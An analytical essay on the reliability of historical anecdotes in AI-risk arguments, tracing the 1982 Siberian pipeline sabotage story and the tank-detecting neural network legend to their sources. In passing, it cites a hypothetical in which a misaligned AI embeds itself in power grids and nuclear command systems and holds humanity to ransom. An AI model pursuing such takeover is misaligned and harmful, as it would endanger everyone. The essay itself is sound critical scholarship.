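# How Reliable Are the Historical Anecdotes Used in Arguments About AI Risk?

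## The stories and what they are used to prove

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), whether they fear advanced AI or think the fear is overblown, often use historical anecdotes. They tell of a Soviet officer who disbelieved his computer, or of a computer worm that wrecked machines in Iran. An anecdote here means a short account, true or false, of one past event, told to support a general claim. Some of the best-known anecdotes are well documented. Others have gained details in the retelling, and at least one probably describes something that never happened.

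*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed policy paper, contains many historical anecdotes. It sets out how states should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI. The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

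*Superintelligence Strategy* says in its introduction that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard read his remarks the very next day and sketched the nuclear chain reaction. It describes AI today as "at a similar stage". A few pages later, it says that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Fear of such a state could tempt its rivals to act first, and the paper cites as a precedent the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. It uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's nuclear program, both as an example of the kind of attack that AI could put within reach of terrorists and as a forerunner of the covert sabotage on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends.

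Much of the paper would still stand without the stories. Its argument that nobody can fully protect a large data centre, for instance, is based on missiles, cooling and construction costs. At certain points, though, the argument depends almost entirely on a story. The clearest example is a passage about the first atomic test. The authors write that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Two sentences later they recommend that humanity keep its tolerance for AI risk near "Compton's threshold". The passage contains no other justification for that figure and no source for it. The bibliography has 52 entries, but the authors cite none of them for the stories about Compton, Rutherford and Szilard, the conquistadors or Stuxnet.

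The Russell story does have a reference, an article by the philosopher Ray Perkins. Perkins (1994) separates two positions that the short version runs together: that the West should wage war on the Soviets now or soon, and that it should do so only on some condition about Soviet behavior. In a later reply to a critic, *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Perkins restated his finding that Russell held only the conditional view between 1945 and 1947. In Perkins's account, Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international controls on armaments, and thought the Soviets would probably give way. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, also reads Russell as threatening war in order to prevent it, but adds that his inaccurate statements in later years made him look as if he had something to hide. Other commentators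 still read Russell as an advocate of preventive war.

The cited source does not support the claim that Russell wanted strikes to "thwart" the Soviet Union's rise. Russell, a famous opponent of war, was still ready to threaten one. This makes the story a weaker precedent for the idea that fear drives states to strike first, but a better one for the idea that a threat can push a rival into accepting inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also make the argument about threats and inspections some pages later, without mentioning Russell.

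### Why arguments about AI borrow their history

No superintelligent machine has ever taken over, so writers who want evidence about the risk must draw it from other cases. Miller (2026) writes in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* that warnings about artificial superintelligence are easy to dismiss as fearmongering because it has never existed. He therefore pairs each of thirteen ways it could go wrong with cases from the past, from Cortés and Pizarro to cancer cells and hospital record systems. One reader welcomed the essay as a "go-to reference" for anyone who asks how an AI could actually take over.

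Arguments about AI risk borrow more history from nuclear weapons than from most other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. This answers the usual objection that software is nothing like a bomb. According to Hatz, the comparison provides a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, as well as cautionary examples of policies that failed. It also makes bold proposals thinkable again by showing that serious people once made them.

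That answer deals with the differences between the technologies, but a lesson can also be wrong because the history behind it is wrong. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, is an example. Among the works that Hatz covers, one holds that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have cemented American dominance. Another blames a combination of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If the first explanation is right, the lesson for AI negotiators is to offer fairer terms, but if the second is right, fairer terms might not have been enough to save the plan.

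It is hard to say how much of the whole debate rests on such material. Hatz selected works because they used nuclear history, so the count of 43 doesn't show what share of all works use it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something as final) and criticized them instead for disregarding "lessons learned from history". They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. If they are right, that partly explains why a good precedent is persuasive, since few other things can make an unobserved event seem plausible. Neither review measured whether the stories change what governments do.

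### The stories as people usually tell them

A handful of cases come up often enough to deserve a careful look. In their usual form, embellishments included, they go like this.

In the early 1980s American intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was stealing Western technology, and let it steal some doctored control software. The software ran a Siberian gas pipeline until June 1982, when it raised the pressure beyond what the joints and welds could withstand. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) quotes the former US official Thomas Reed calling the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space", and gives the size of the blast as three kilotons.

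The tank story comes from machine learning. In it, Army researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick out camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does very well in the laboratory but fails on new pictures. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of this. The calculated chance was lower, and the test went ahead.

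Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He judged that a real attack would be far larger, reported the warning as a false alarm and so prevented a nuclear war. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank, discusses this incident alongside two other close calls. One is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy overruled almost all his advisers and chose a blockade over air strikes. The other is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Fearing that it hid a real attack, Soviet leaders readied nuclear weapons, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to respond in kind. Many accounts add Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962, who alone refused to let it fire a nuclear torpedo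 at the American ships harassing it.

Stuxnet spread through ordinary computers until it reached the machines that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. It spun the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

The story of Rutherford and Szilard is told to show that an expert can fail to see what is coming. People who play down the danger of AI tell stories about earlier inventions, such as the railway, that respectable people wrongly expected to ruin health or morals. They use these stories to show that the public can be frightened without reason.

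### Four jobs for a story

Whether any of these stories is reliable enough depends on how it is used. A story can serve four purposes in an argument, and some require much more factual accuracy than others.

The weakest claim a story can support is that something can happen. A case used only for this is an existence proof, and one is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet this way when they list covert sabotage among the ways to stop a rival's AI project, since code has damaged closely guarded machinery before. The event need not be typical or very large, but it must have happened. If no doctored software blew up a pipeline in 1982, that story is not evidence that software can be used for sabotage, however plausible it sounds, and anyone who relied on it needs another case. An existence proof also covers only what occurred. Miller moves from Stuxnet to a misaligned AI, one whose goals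 differ from those of the people it serves, that embeds itself in power grids and nuclear command systems and holds humanity to ransom. Stuxnet shows that code can break centrifuges without the plant's operators noticing, but people chose its target, so the case doesn't show that software can choose one for itself.

Often the teller wants to explain how something works. The story of the tank network illustrates how a system trained on examples may learn an accidental feature of those examples and still pass every test its makers thought of. The story need not be true for this purpose, but the mechanism must be real, and the evidence for it can come from elsewhere. A lecturer could say "imagine a network that learned the weather" and lose very little. But a teller who uses the story as a parable has to label it as one, or listeners will take it for a report of an experiment and count it as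 evidence.

An anecdote about a real event can still mislead if it picks out the wrong cause. Hendrycks and colleagues use the conquest of the Aztecs to illustrate overwhelming superiority. According to Miller, Cortés had only modest advantages and won through good timing, terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. The difference matters for AI because there may be no defence against overwhelming superiority, but a conqueror who needs local allies can fail without them.

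Showing frequency takes far more evidence. The teller claims that something happens often, or nearly always, and offers cases as a sample. Miller makes this kind of claim when he concludes that "again and again" the losers let a more capable force inside their defences and trusted rules or shared interests to restrain it. The railway argument also implies a general pattern, that alarm about new technology is usually mistaken. Such claims need the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases, including those nobody retells. Suppose that ten small expeditions toppled an empire and ninety others sank, starved or sailed home. A writer who collects only conquests finds ten successes in ten, although the base rate is one in ten. Replying to a comment on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".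 The railway argument likewise needs to include the warnings that came true alongside those that did not.

Some writers do look for rates. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered reference classes, groups of past events similar enough to serve as a starting point for a forecast, while granting that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Readers can dispute the choice of classes, but that is the right thing to dispute. A vivid story is a poor substitute for a rate. According to the essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, most stories are too specific to be probable, and they follow short, simple chains of causes, while real events have many causes at once.

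Finally, some stories are used as models of conduct: someone once acted well or badly, and we should learn from it. Hendrycks and colleagues use Compton's threshold this way. The Brookings commentary uses Petrov's restraint, along with Kennedy's and Perroots's, to support the view that no AI should ever have the power to start a nuclear war. For a story to work as a model, the event must have happened, the person must have acted for the reason given, and the act must have been wise on the information available at the time, not merely lucky. If the teller adds that the act averted a disaster, the disaster must have been likely without it. The commentary concedes that whether an AI would have reached Petrov's conclusion "is anyone's guess". The argument therefore depends on what a machine might have done in 1983 and on what Petrov's superiors would have done with a different report, and neither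 is a matter of record.

One story can serve several of these purposes, and tellers switch between them. The Petrov incident proves that a warning system can report missiles that do not exist. People also cite it in lists of close calls as evidence that the world has often come near to war, and at commemorations as a lesson in staying calm. Doubt about whether Petrov personally averted a war weakens the last two uses but not the first.

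### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check the event before the lesson drawn from it, because if the story fails there, the remaining checks are unnecessary. The first step is to find the earliest traceable account. For the Siberian pipeline, that means finding out who first reported the explosion and how he could have known about it. The next step is to check whether anyone else knew of the event independently, or whether writers have only repeated one another, as they may have done with the tank network. Checking a figure such as Compton's means finding out who calculated it and exactly what that person calculated.

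The difficulty with the Petrov story is knowing what would have happened if he had acted differently. For Arkhipov and Able Archer, historians can compare participants' recollections with the archives. Stuxnet certainly existed, but how far it set Iran back is less clear. The next questions are why the teller chose Rutherford rather than an expert whose scepticism proved sound, and whether a handful of near misses can yield a probability of disaster. Most disputes about analogies begin with whether a lesson from bombs or centrifuges applies to AI, but that question is better asked after these. The teller then knows which parts of the story hold up and can decide whether to keep it, qualify it or find a better one.

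## Finding the first telling: the 1982 Siberian pipeline explosion

According to the story, American intelligence destroyed part of a Soviet gas pipeline in Siberia in 1982 using a logic bomb, which is code hidden in software that causes damage when a set condition is met, such as a certain date arriving. The attack would have happened almost three decades before researchers discovered Stuxnet, a better documented case of sabotage by software. Nobody seems to have published the story before February 2004, and its short history in print makes it a good case for learning how to trace an anecdote.

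The first telling of an event is its earliest traceable account. A researcher can find it by starting from any recent version and tracing each source back to the one before, noting the dates. Unusual phrases help because writers tend to copy them unchanged. Each step also involves checking how the writer could have known what happened. The search ends with someone who was there or with a record made at the time. The researcher can then read that earliest account in full and note what it leaves out, because any detail that appears only in later versions needs its own source.

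### From the newspapers back to one man

In many versions of the pipeline story, the software "was programmed to go haywire". Those words come from *At the Abyss*, a memoir Thomas Reed published in March 2004. Reed had been Secretary of the Air Force and had served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff from January 1982 to June 1983.

According to *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (Reed, 2004), an excerpt from the memoir, the Soviets wanted software to control the valves, compressors and storage sites of a new gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The United States refused to sell it to them, so the KGB sent an agent to steal it from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence knew about the plan and, with the help of some Canadians, altered the code before the agent stole it. The software ran the pipeline well for a while, then raised the pressure.

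Reed also describes what happened in Washington. Infrared satellites detected a large event in an empty part of the Soviet Union, and NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, feared a missile launch. The Air Force's chief of intelligence rated the event at three kilotons, equal to 3,000 tons of TNT. He was puzzled that the Vela satellites, which the United States used to detect nuclear explosions, had registered no electromagnetic pulse. Then Gus Weiss, an economist on the council's staff, told his colleagues not to worry, though he didn't tell Reed why for another twenty years.

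Reed remembered the alarm and Weiss's remark firsthand, but he had no direct part in the sabotage and learned of it from Weiss. His chapter draws on Weiss's unpublished notes and in places quotes them. The first telling of the sabotage is therefore Weiss's. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the book came out, so reporters who read it could not question him.

The newspapers got the story from Reed, so the five articles described here count as one source. William Safire told it first, in a *New York Times* column of 2 February 2004, which the Taipei Times reprinted two days later. Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration and could have had information of his own, but he relies on Reed's forthcoming book and quotes it for the explosion. On 27 February the *Washington Post* ran a news report based on the same book and an interview with Reed. The Moscow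 Times carried that report as *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, and The Vindicator, in Ohio, ran a shorter version as *Book reveals sabotage by CIA*.

Even then, it was easy to mistake a repeated account for a second source, which is how citation cascades often begin. On the day of Safire's column, Princeton CITP's *Safire*, a post on a Princeton University technology blog, warned that there was no corroboration yet. When the *Post* report appeared, Freedom to Tinker's *U.S. Fed Trojan-Horse Technology to Soviet Spies*, on the same blog, said that the report "confirms a story told by William Safire". A commenter replied "Repetition != confirmation" (in programming, "!=" means "is not equal to"), objecting that both accounts echoed Reed's book.

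### What Weiss had already published

Weiss had described the operation in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, eight years before Reed's book. People sometimes cite that article as evidence that the explosion happened. One reader of the Princeton blog did so within days of Safire's column, pointing out that the CIA "has it on their website".

Most of the account in *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) is well supported. In 1970 the KGB set up a new branch, Directorate T, to acquire Western science and technology. Its field officers were known as Line X. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material they collected, began spying for France under the code name Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 documents, which became known as the Farewell dossier. They named more than 200 Line X officers and listed the technology the Soviets still wanted. President Mitterrand of France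 told Reagan about the source in July 1981.

Evidence for this part also comes from sources other than Weiss. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), published in a journal for former intelligence officers, recounts that France expelled 47 Soviet diplomats. Two former heads of the French service that ran Vetrov have also written about the case. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, confirmed that his service had undercover agents who tried to obtain banned Western equipment, and added that the KGB checked its purchases thoroughly.

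Weiss came up with the plan to exploit the Soviet shopping list. He writes that he went to CIA director William Casey in January 1982 and proposed giving Line X products that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. The results he lists include doctored computer chips in Soviet military equipment, misleading information about stealth aircraft, and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also writes that "flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline".

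Weiss says nothing else about a pipeline in that article. Turbines are the machines that drive a gas pipeline's compressors, and he does not say whether these ones ever failed. He also does not mention doctored control software, a Canadian company or an explosion. The explosion may still have been secret in 1996, so the omission does not show that Weiss made it up later, but the article does not confirm Reed's account.

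Weiss and Reed also disagree about whether the Soviets discovered the program. Weiss wrote that "it was never detected", while Reed says the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology, and that their confusion was the purpose of the whole operation. Reed also puts Weiss's visit to Casey in December 1981, a month earlier than Weiss does. These differences would be trivial between two witnesses, but they matter here because Reed was working from Weiss's notes.

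### The case against

Soon after the book came out, Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the American account "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB veteran denies CIA caused 82 blast*, he describes a different event in April 1982, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk. Builders had laid a gas pipe through marshland without the weights needed to hold it down or a bend to absorb changes in temperature. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded. At night it shrank and snapped, and the flames ignited a second pipe 12 metres away. Pilots saw the blaze from the air. Nobody was hurt, and Chelyabinsk went without natural gas for the day it took workers to rebuild the damaged sections. The pipes were not part of the export line to Western Europe. Pchelintsev said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

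Pchelintsev was defending his old service from memory, 22 years later, and he relied on the findings of a government commission. Reed replied that no such findings from the Soviet era deserved trust, because a commission's job was to protect state secrets. Still, Pchelintsev admitted to shoddy building work that the authorities had kept quiet, which reflects badly on the Soviet state. The fire he described also resembles the event Reed remembered: a huge blaze in the Siberian wilderness, without casualties, at a time when Reed was already on the council's staff.

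If the April fire caused the alarm in Washington, doctored software was almost certainly not responsible. Reed writes that Reagan approved the plan in January 1982 and that shipments began "within a few months". In a March 2004 interview, he said the hidden code let the pipeline run normally for "four or five months". Even if the first shipment left in March and Soviet engineers installed the software the same day, the earliest explosion would have come in July, too late for both the April fire and Safire's date of June.

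Another problem is that Reed describes software "operating this whole new pipeline system", but the line from Siberia to Western Europe was not complete until 1984, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Trans-Siberian Pipeline*. Other pipes from the same gas field were already working in 1982, including the ones that burned near Tobolsk, so the software could in principle have run one of those. But that would differ from Reed's story, in which the target was the Soviet Union's export income.

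Engineers have objected to the mechanism. Their objections and many of the other published doubts appear in the answer to a question that the user dont_shog_me_bro posted on a website for checking doubtful claims. Zakhmatov and two co-authors, writing in Kiev in 2011, quote a specialist who spent 250 days a year from 1980 to 1982 repairing gas pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen. He took part in the work after every major accident of those years and never heard of this one. He says that operators ran the pipelines mostly by hand, and that computer control arrived only in the late 1990s. He adds that relief valves along the pipe would have let out excess pressure whatever the control system did. He also rejects the three-kiloton figure, because gas escaping in the open mixes with the wind and disperses before it can explode with such force.

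The point about computers is the weakest of these. Another participant in the discussion noted that programmable controllers were already running pumps and valves in small wastewater plants by then, and Reed says the Soviets had bought early computers abroad for the pipeline. The relief valves are harder to explain away, because a defender of the story would have to suppose that they failed too, or that the saboteurs had found a way to bypass them.

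Scholars who looked for confirmation came back without it. The political scientist Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), found no press reports from 1982 that would confirm the explosion. He called the evidence "so thin and questionable" that it could not count as a proven case of a successful logic bomb. Rid had a stake in the matter, since he was arguing that no cyber attack had ever been violent, and a blast of three kilotons would have been an awkward exception. The historian David Painter of Georgetown University also failed to find independent confirmation. He thought that Reed had an unsure grasp of Soviet geography and of how gas pipelines work. (Reed takes the pipeline through Kazakhstan, for example, which the export line did not cross.)

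The most damaging testimony comes from Reed himself. In October 2010, the journalist Kim Zetter asked him whether he believed what Weiss had told him about the pipeline. Reed was still sure about the wider campaign of doctored technology and remembered an event that had puzzled the intelligence community. But he accepted that both his memory and Weiss's might have changed over the years, and that any explosion might have had nothing to do with the software. "Whether it was true or not I do not know," he said. Writers who have cited Reed for the explosion since Zetter published the interview in her 2014 book, *Countdown to Zero Day*, have relied on a source who no longer vouches for it.

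### Could secrecy explain the silence?

Defenders of the story can reply that both governments had good reasons to hide what happened. Safire wrote that the KGB would not complain publicly that it had been tricked. Reed wrote that officials wrote no memoranda about the whole project, because they worried about the security of the council's new computer network.

Secrecy does sometimes hide real events. In the 1970s officials dismissed Weiss's warnings about Soviet theft for lack of evidence, but Vetrov's documents later proved him right. "Having no evidence does not mean it is not true," Weiss wrote in his article. Pchelintsev's fire is another example, because the public did not hear of it until Reed's book came out.

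The reply works less well for the years that followed. In 1989 the Soviet news agency Tass announced that an explosion near the Siberian city of Norilsk had destroyed two and a half miles of gas pipeline, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Damages Siberian Gas Pipeline*. Soviet officials were also sometimes willing to complain about Western sabotage, despite the embarrassment. Rid describes a short book by a Soviet general, Nikolai Brusnitsin, with a chapter on tampering with imported computers. The general's most drastic example was a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a shoe factory. Since he thought that case worth publishing, he would surely have wanted to mention a sabotaged pipeline if he had known of one.

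On the American side, Reed's point about memoranda applies only to people who knew about the sabotage, and NORAD and the Air Force did not know. If their officers wondered whether a nuclear device had gone off in Siberia, they would have written reports, and the government could release those without revealing anything about the software. In 2010 the National Security Archive, a private research group that gets government documents declassified, requested records on the explosion under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024 Oleson wrote that the government had still released nothing to confirm the story.

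Western gas customers also had no reason to keep the explosion secret. Oleson writes that it interrupted deliveries to Western buyers and cost the Soviet Union billions of dollars. Gas companies and newspapers in West Germany or France would have noticed a loss on that scale.

Reed also argued that the CIA had vetted his account and cleared it for publication. The agency reviews memoirs to keep classified information out of print, so its clearance does not show that a memoir is accurate. He added that several senior Reagan officials had confirmed that their colleague Weiss was reliable, but he did not say that any of them had independent knowledge of the explosion.

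Testimony from people who worked on the altered code could still make the story credible. In 2004 another reader of the Princeton blog pointed out that somebody must have written and tested the code, and said he would believe the story if one or two of those people came forward with credible details. Neither Reed nor Safire names the Canadian company, so outsiders do not know where to look for these people.

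### How the details changed

Reed's passage about the explosion gives no date. Safire dated the explosion to June 1982, and Reed told the *Washington Post* that it happened in the summer. In 2010 the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* put it "around Halloween 1982". In October of that year, Melito (2010) gave the date as October 1982 in *Farewell*, a post on an engineering blog, and presented it as Reed's own account, so readers of the post would think the date came from an eyewitness.

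The reported size of the blast also changed. The Archive's post compares it to one-seventh of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, while Damn Interesting (2007), a website of curious true stories, puts it at about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb. Both comparisons come from the same estimate of three kilotons, which is about a seventh of the usual figure for the Nagasaki bomb and about a quarter of a low figure for Hiroshima. That estimate was an officer's rating of something he had not yet identified, as Reed remembered it two decades later.

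Accounts also disagree about the number of deaths. Reed reports no casualties. Alexander Klimburg, who writes on cyber conflict, describes a 2012 Canadian television documentary in which a former Soviet deputy minister said the explosion killed dozens of people. The deputy minister is the closest the story has to a second witness, but he placed the explosion in 1983 and on a different pipeline, so he may well have been describing another accident.

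Sceptics have been careless too. Pchelintsev headed the KGB in one region, but a review of Rid's book in Inside Story calls him "the former head of the KGB" and changes the marsh he described to thawing tundra. Painter writes that the *Moscow Times* report blamed operator error, but Pchelintsev had blamed the builders. In 2019 an entertainment website cited an unnamed intelligence source who said that an engineer kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipe until a passing train ignited the gas. That sounds much like the disaster near Ufa in June 1989, when passing trains ignited gas from a leaking pipeline and hundreds of people died. Someone seems to have used that accident to debunk the 1982 explosion. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020) also remembered a blast near Ufa in the late 1980s when he read about the Siberian one.

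Respectable organisations have helped spread the story. The National Security Archive's post presents it as fact from the first sentence, even though the Archive's purpose is to find documents. The writer admits only at the end to having found no primary sources or government records and to relying largely on Reed. Oleson also presents the explosion as fact in his main text, and puts the conflicting dates and scholars' doubts in footnotes. The Baker Institute's *Canada’s Natural Gas Distribution Network is the Latest Target for Russian Hackers* is more careful. It describes the explosion as part of the "lore" of cyberattacks on energy and credits the account to Reed.

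People who disapproved of the operation did not check the story either. In his Moscow Times column *Farewell Dossier*, Matt Bivens called the sabotage "criminal stupidity" and an act of war, and asked what would have happened if the Soviets had taken the blast for a nuclear attack. He drew on the same pages of Reed's book as Safire and reached the opposite conclusion about the operation, but he did not ask whether the blast had happened.

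### The pipeline in Turkey

A later pipeline story seems at first to make the Siberian one more plausible. In August 2008 an explosion hit the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline at Refahiye in Turkey, and Kurdish militants claimed responsibility. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, that hackers had shut down the alarms and raised the pressure in the pipe.

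Here the explosion certainly happened, but its cause is disputed. *Cyberwar revisionism*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes sentences from the Bloomberg report and objects to them. For instance, Bloomberg repeated a claim from unnamed sources that the bank JPMorgan blamed Russian spies for a break-in at its network. The blogger responds by citing a report that the FBI had ruled out the Russian government. This provides little direct evidence about the pipeline, but it is a reason to be wary of the reporters' use of anonymous sources. People who know one of these pipeline stories may find the other easier to believe, although neither provides any evidence for the other.

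### What is left of the story

Direct uses of the Siberian explosion are hard to find in writing about AI, even in work on hidden backdoors in models, tampering with chips or sabotage between states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, uses Stuxnet as its precedent for sabotage. The pipeline story reaches debates about AI mainly through cyber policy, where it is often the first example in histories of attacks on infrastructure. Some specialists in that field are cautious about it. Klimburg chose it as his favourite hack in history but added, "If it really happened".

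The part of the affair that Weiss described in 1996 is the best one to use in an argument about chips or software that pass inspection and fail later. It doesn't include an explosion, but a CIA journal published it and Reed never retracted it. Its weakness is that the reports of success come mostly from people on the American side.

The parts of the story deserve quite different degrees of belief:

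| Part of the story | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vetrov gave France thousands of KGB documents on the theft of Western technology | Established | American and French accounts agree, and expulsions followed |
| The CIA passed doctored technology to the KGB | Well supported | Weiss described the program in a CIA journal; its effects are less certain |
| Flawed turbines went into a Soviet gas pipeline | Plausible | Weiss mentions them in one clause |
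| A large gas fire broke out in western Siberia in 1982 | Probable | Pchelintsev describes one, and Reed recalls an alarm in Washington |
| The blast reached three kilotons | Very doubtful | The figure rests on Reed's memory of an early rating, and a pipeline specialist rejects it |
| The Soviets ran a pipeline on doctored Canadian software | Unconfirmed | The claim comes from Weiss, through Reed |
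| That software caused the explosion | Probably false | The dates do not fit, no record has surfaced, and Reed no longer vouches for it |

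## Separating confirmation from repetition: the tank-detecting neural network

For more than thirty years, textbooks, lecturers and newspapers have repeated the story of a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather instead. None of the people telling it claims to have been there. The many retellings make it look far better supported than the story of the exploding pipeline, which goes back to one man, but a reader needs to know how many of them are independent before treating them as evidence. A source is independent if its account of the event does not come from another source already counted.

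In the most detailed versions, Army researchers take 100 photographs of woodland with camouflaged tanks and 100 without. They train the network on half the photographs and test it on the other half, which it classifies without a mistake. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers' test did not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same difference in weather as the training photographs.

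### Many tellers and no witness

The writer Gwern Branwen wanted a proper source for this story because a true case would be valuable to people working on AI safety, but couldn't find one for more than five years. In a more serious attempt, Branwen collected about two dozen versions of the story and arranged them by decade in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

The versions differ on nearly every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War of 1991. The network has to tell tanks from trees, American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. It learns instead the colour of the sky, the angle of the shadows or, in a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers find out within hours, in front of an audience of officers, or when robot tanks start firing wildly on a hazy day.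 A version printed in 1992 has the tanks in sunshine, while many later ones have them under cloud.

The tank story's missing source is a bigger problem than its contradictions, because people garble real events too. Gwern compares it with another piece of AI folklore, in which the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That story is badly distorted, but it can be traced to a 1955 proposal in which ten researchers hoped to make "a significant advance" in two months. Writers who give a reference for the tank story usually cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus or someone equally recent, and those citations lead no further back.

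Where the versions agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A 1998 web page by Neil Fraser, a 2003 computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, and a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, all describe 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, half of them held back, and the Pentagon running its own tests. People who had learned of a real event separately would be unlikely to choose the same details in the same order, so these writers probably took them from one another or from a common version.

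### How a "legend" lost its label

In their 1992 article *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the tank story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the approach to AI that uses neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in almost the same words that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) noticed that the book leaves out "the legend of" and so presents the story as fact. Neither the article nor the book cites a source. Nobody has explained the omission, which may have been made only to save space.

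Gwern found a few older traces of the story. A similar one appears in a BBC documentary series broadcast in November 1991. One reader remembered hearing the story in a university course in 1990, and another said he had heard a version about pigeons in 1984.

There was also a real tank project. In a 1991 foreword, the engineer Laveen Kanal recalled working at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 on a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. He and N. C. Randall published the method in 1964. According to Kanal, the network worked well enough that the Army agency that paid for it classified the final reports, and he mentions no embarrassing failure. The network was also unlikely to make the famous mistake, because Kanal's team put the photographs through a filter that picked out edges. An earlier report from the project noted that this removes the overall level of brightness.

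The best candidate for the source of the story's weather detail is a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He recalled hearing a talk at a meeting in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not tell Yudkowsky that anyone had checked this.

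Gwern suggests that Fredkin was responding to Kanal and Randall's work. In this reconstruction, nobody at the talk could answer him, and people who liked his point repeated it until the story presented a possible flaw as an actual one. The researchers' later reports were secret, so they could not easily reply in print. Later tellers then had to invent an explanation of how the Army discovered the mistake.

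This is plausible, and Gwern adds that the number of images in the 1964 study resembles the number in the legend. But Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the year. He remembered pictures of a field and a net that learned by training, whereas Kanal's team used aerial photographs and calculated the network's weights statistically. He is also the only source for the claim that he asked the question, and he was recalling it fifty years later. We can be fairly confident that the failure never happened as people tell it, but much less confident about exactly where the story began. Some other Army project could have failed in secret, although Gwern would expect reports of it to have surfaced by now.

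Yudkowsky was more careful than most when he retold the story in 2008. He wrote that he had never tracked down an original source and called it a parable "which might or might not be fact". But writers who repeat the story can leave out such a caveat, as Dreyfus did, and their readers won't see it.

The mistake itself is real, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described making it in a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. His student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of the images it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich said he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His account is better evidence than all the tank stories combined, because he was there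 and was admitting an embarrassing mistake of his own.

A similar legend may already be forming. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people could spot the fault. A year later, a writer retold this as a case of a network going wrong by accident.

### Incident 29

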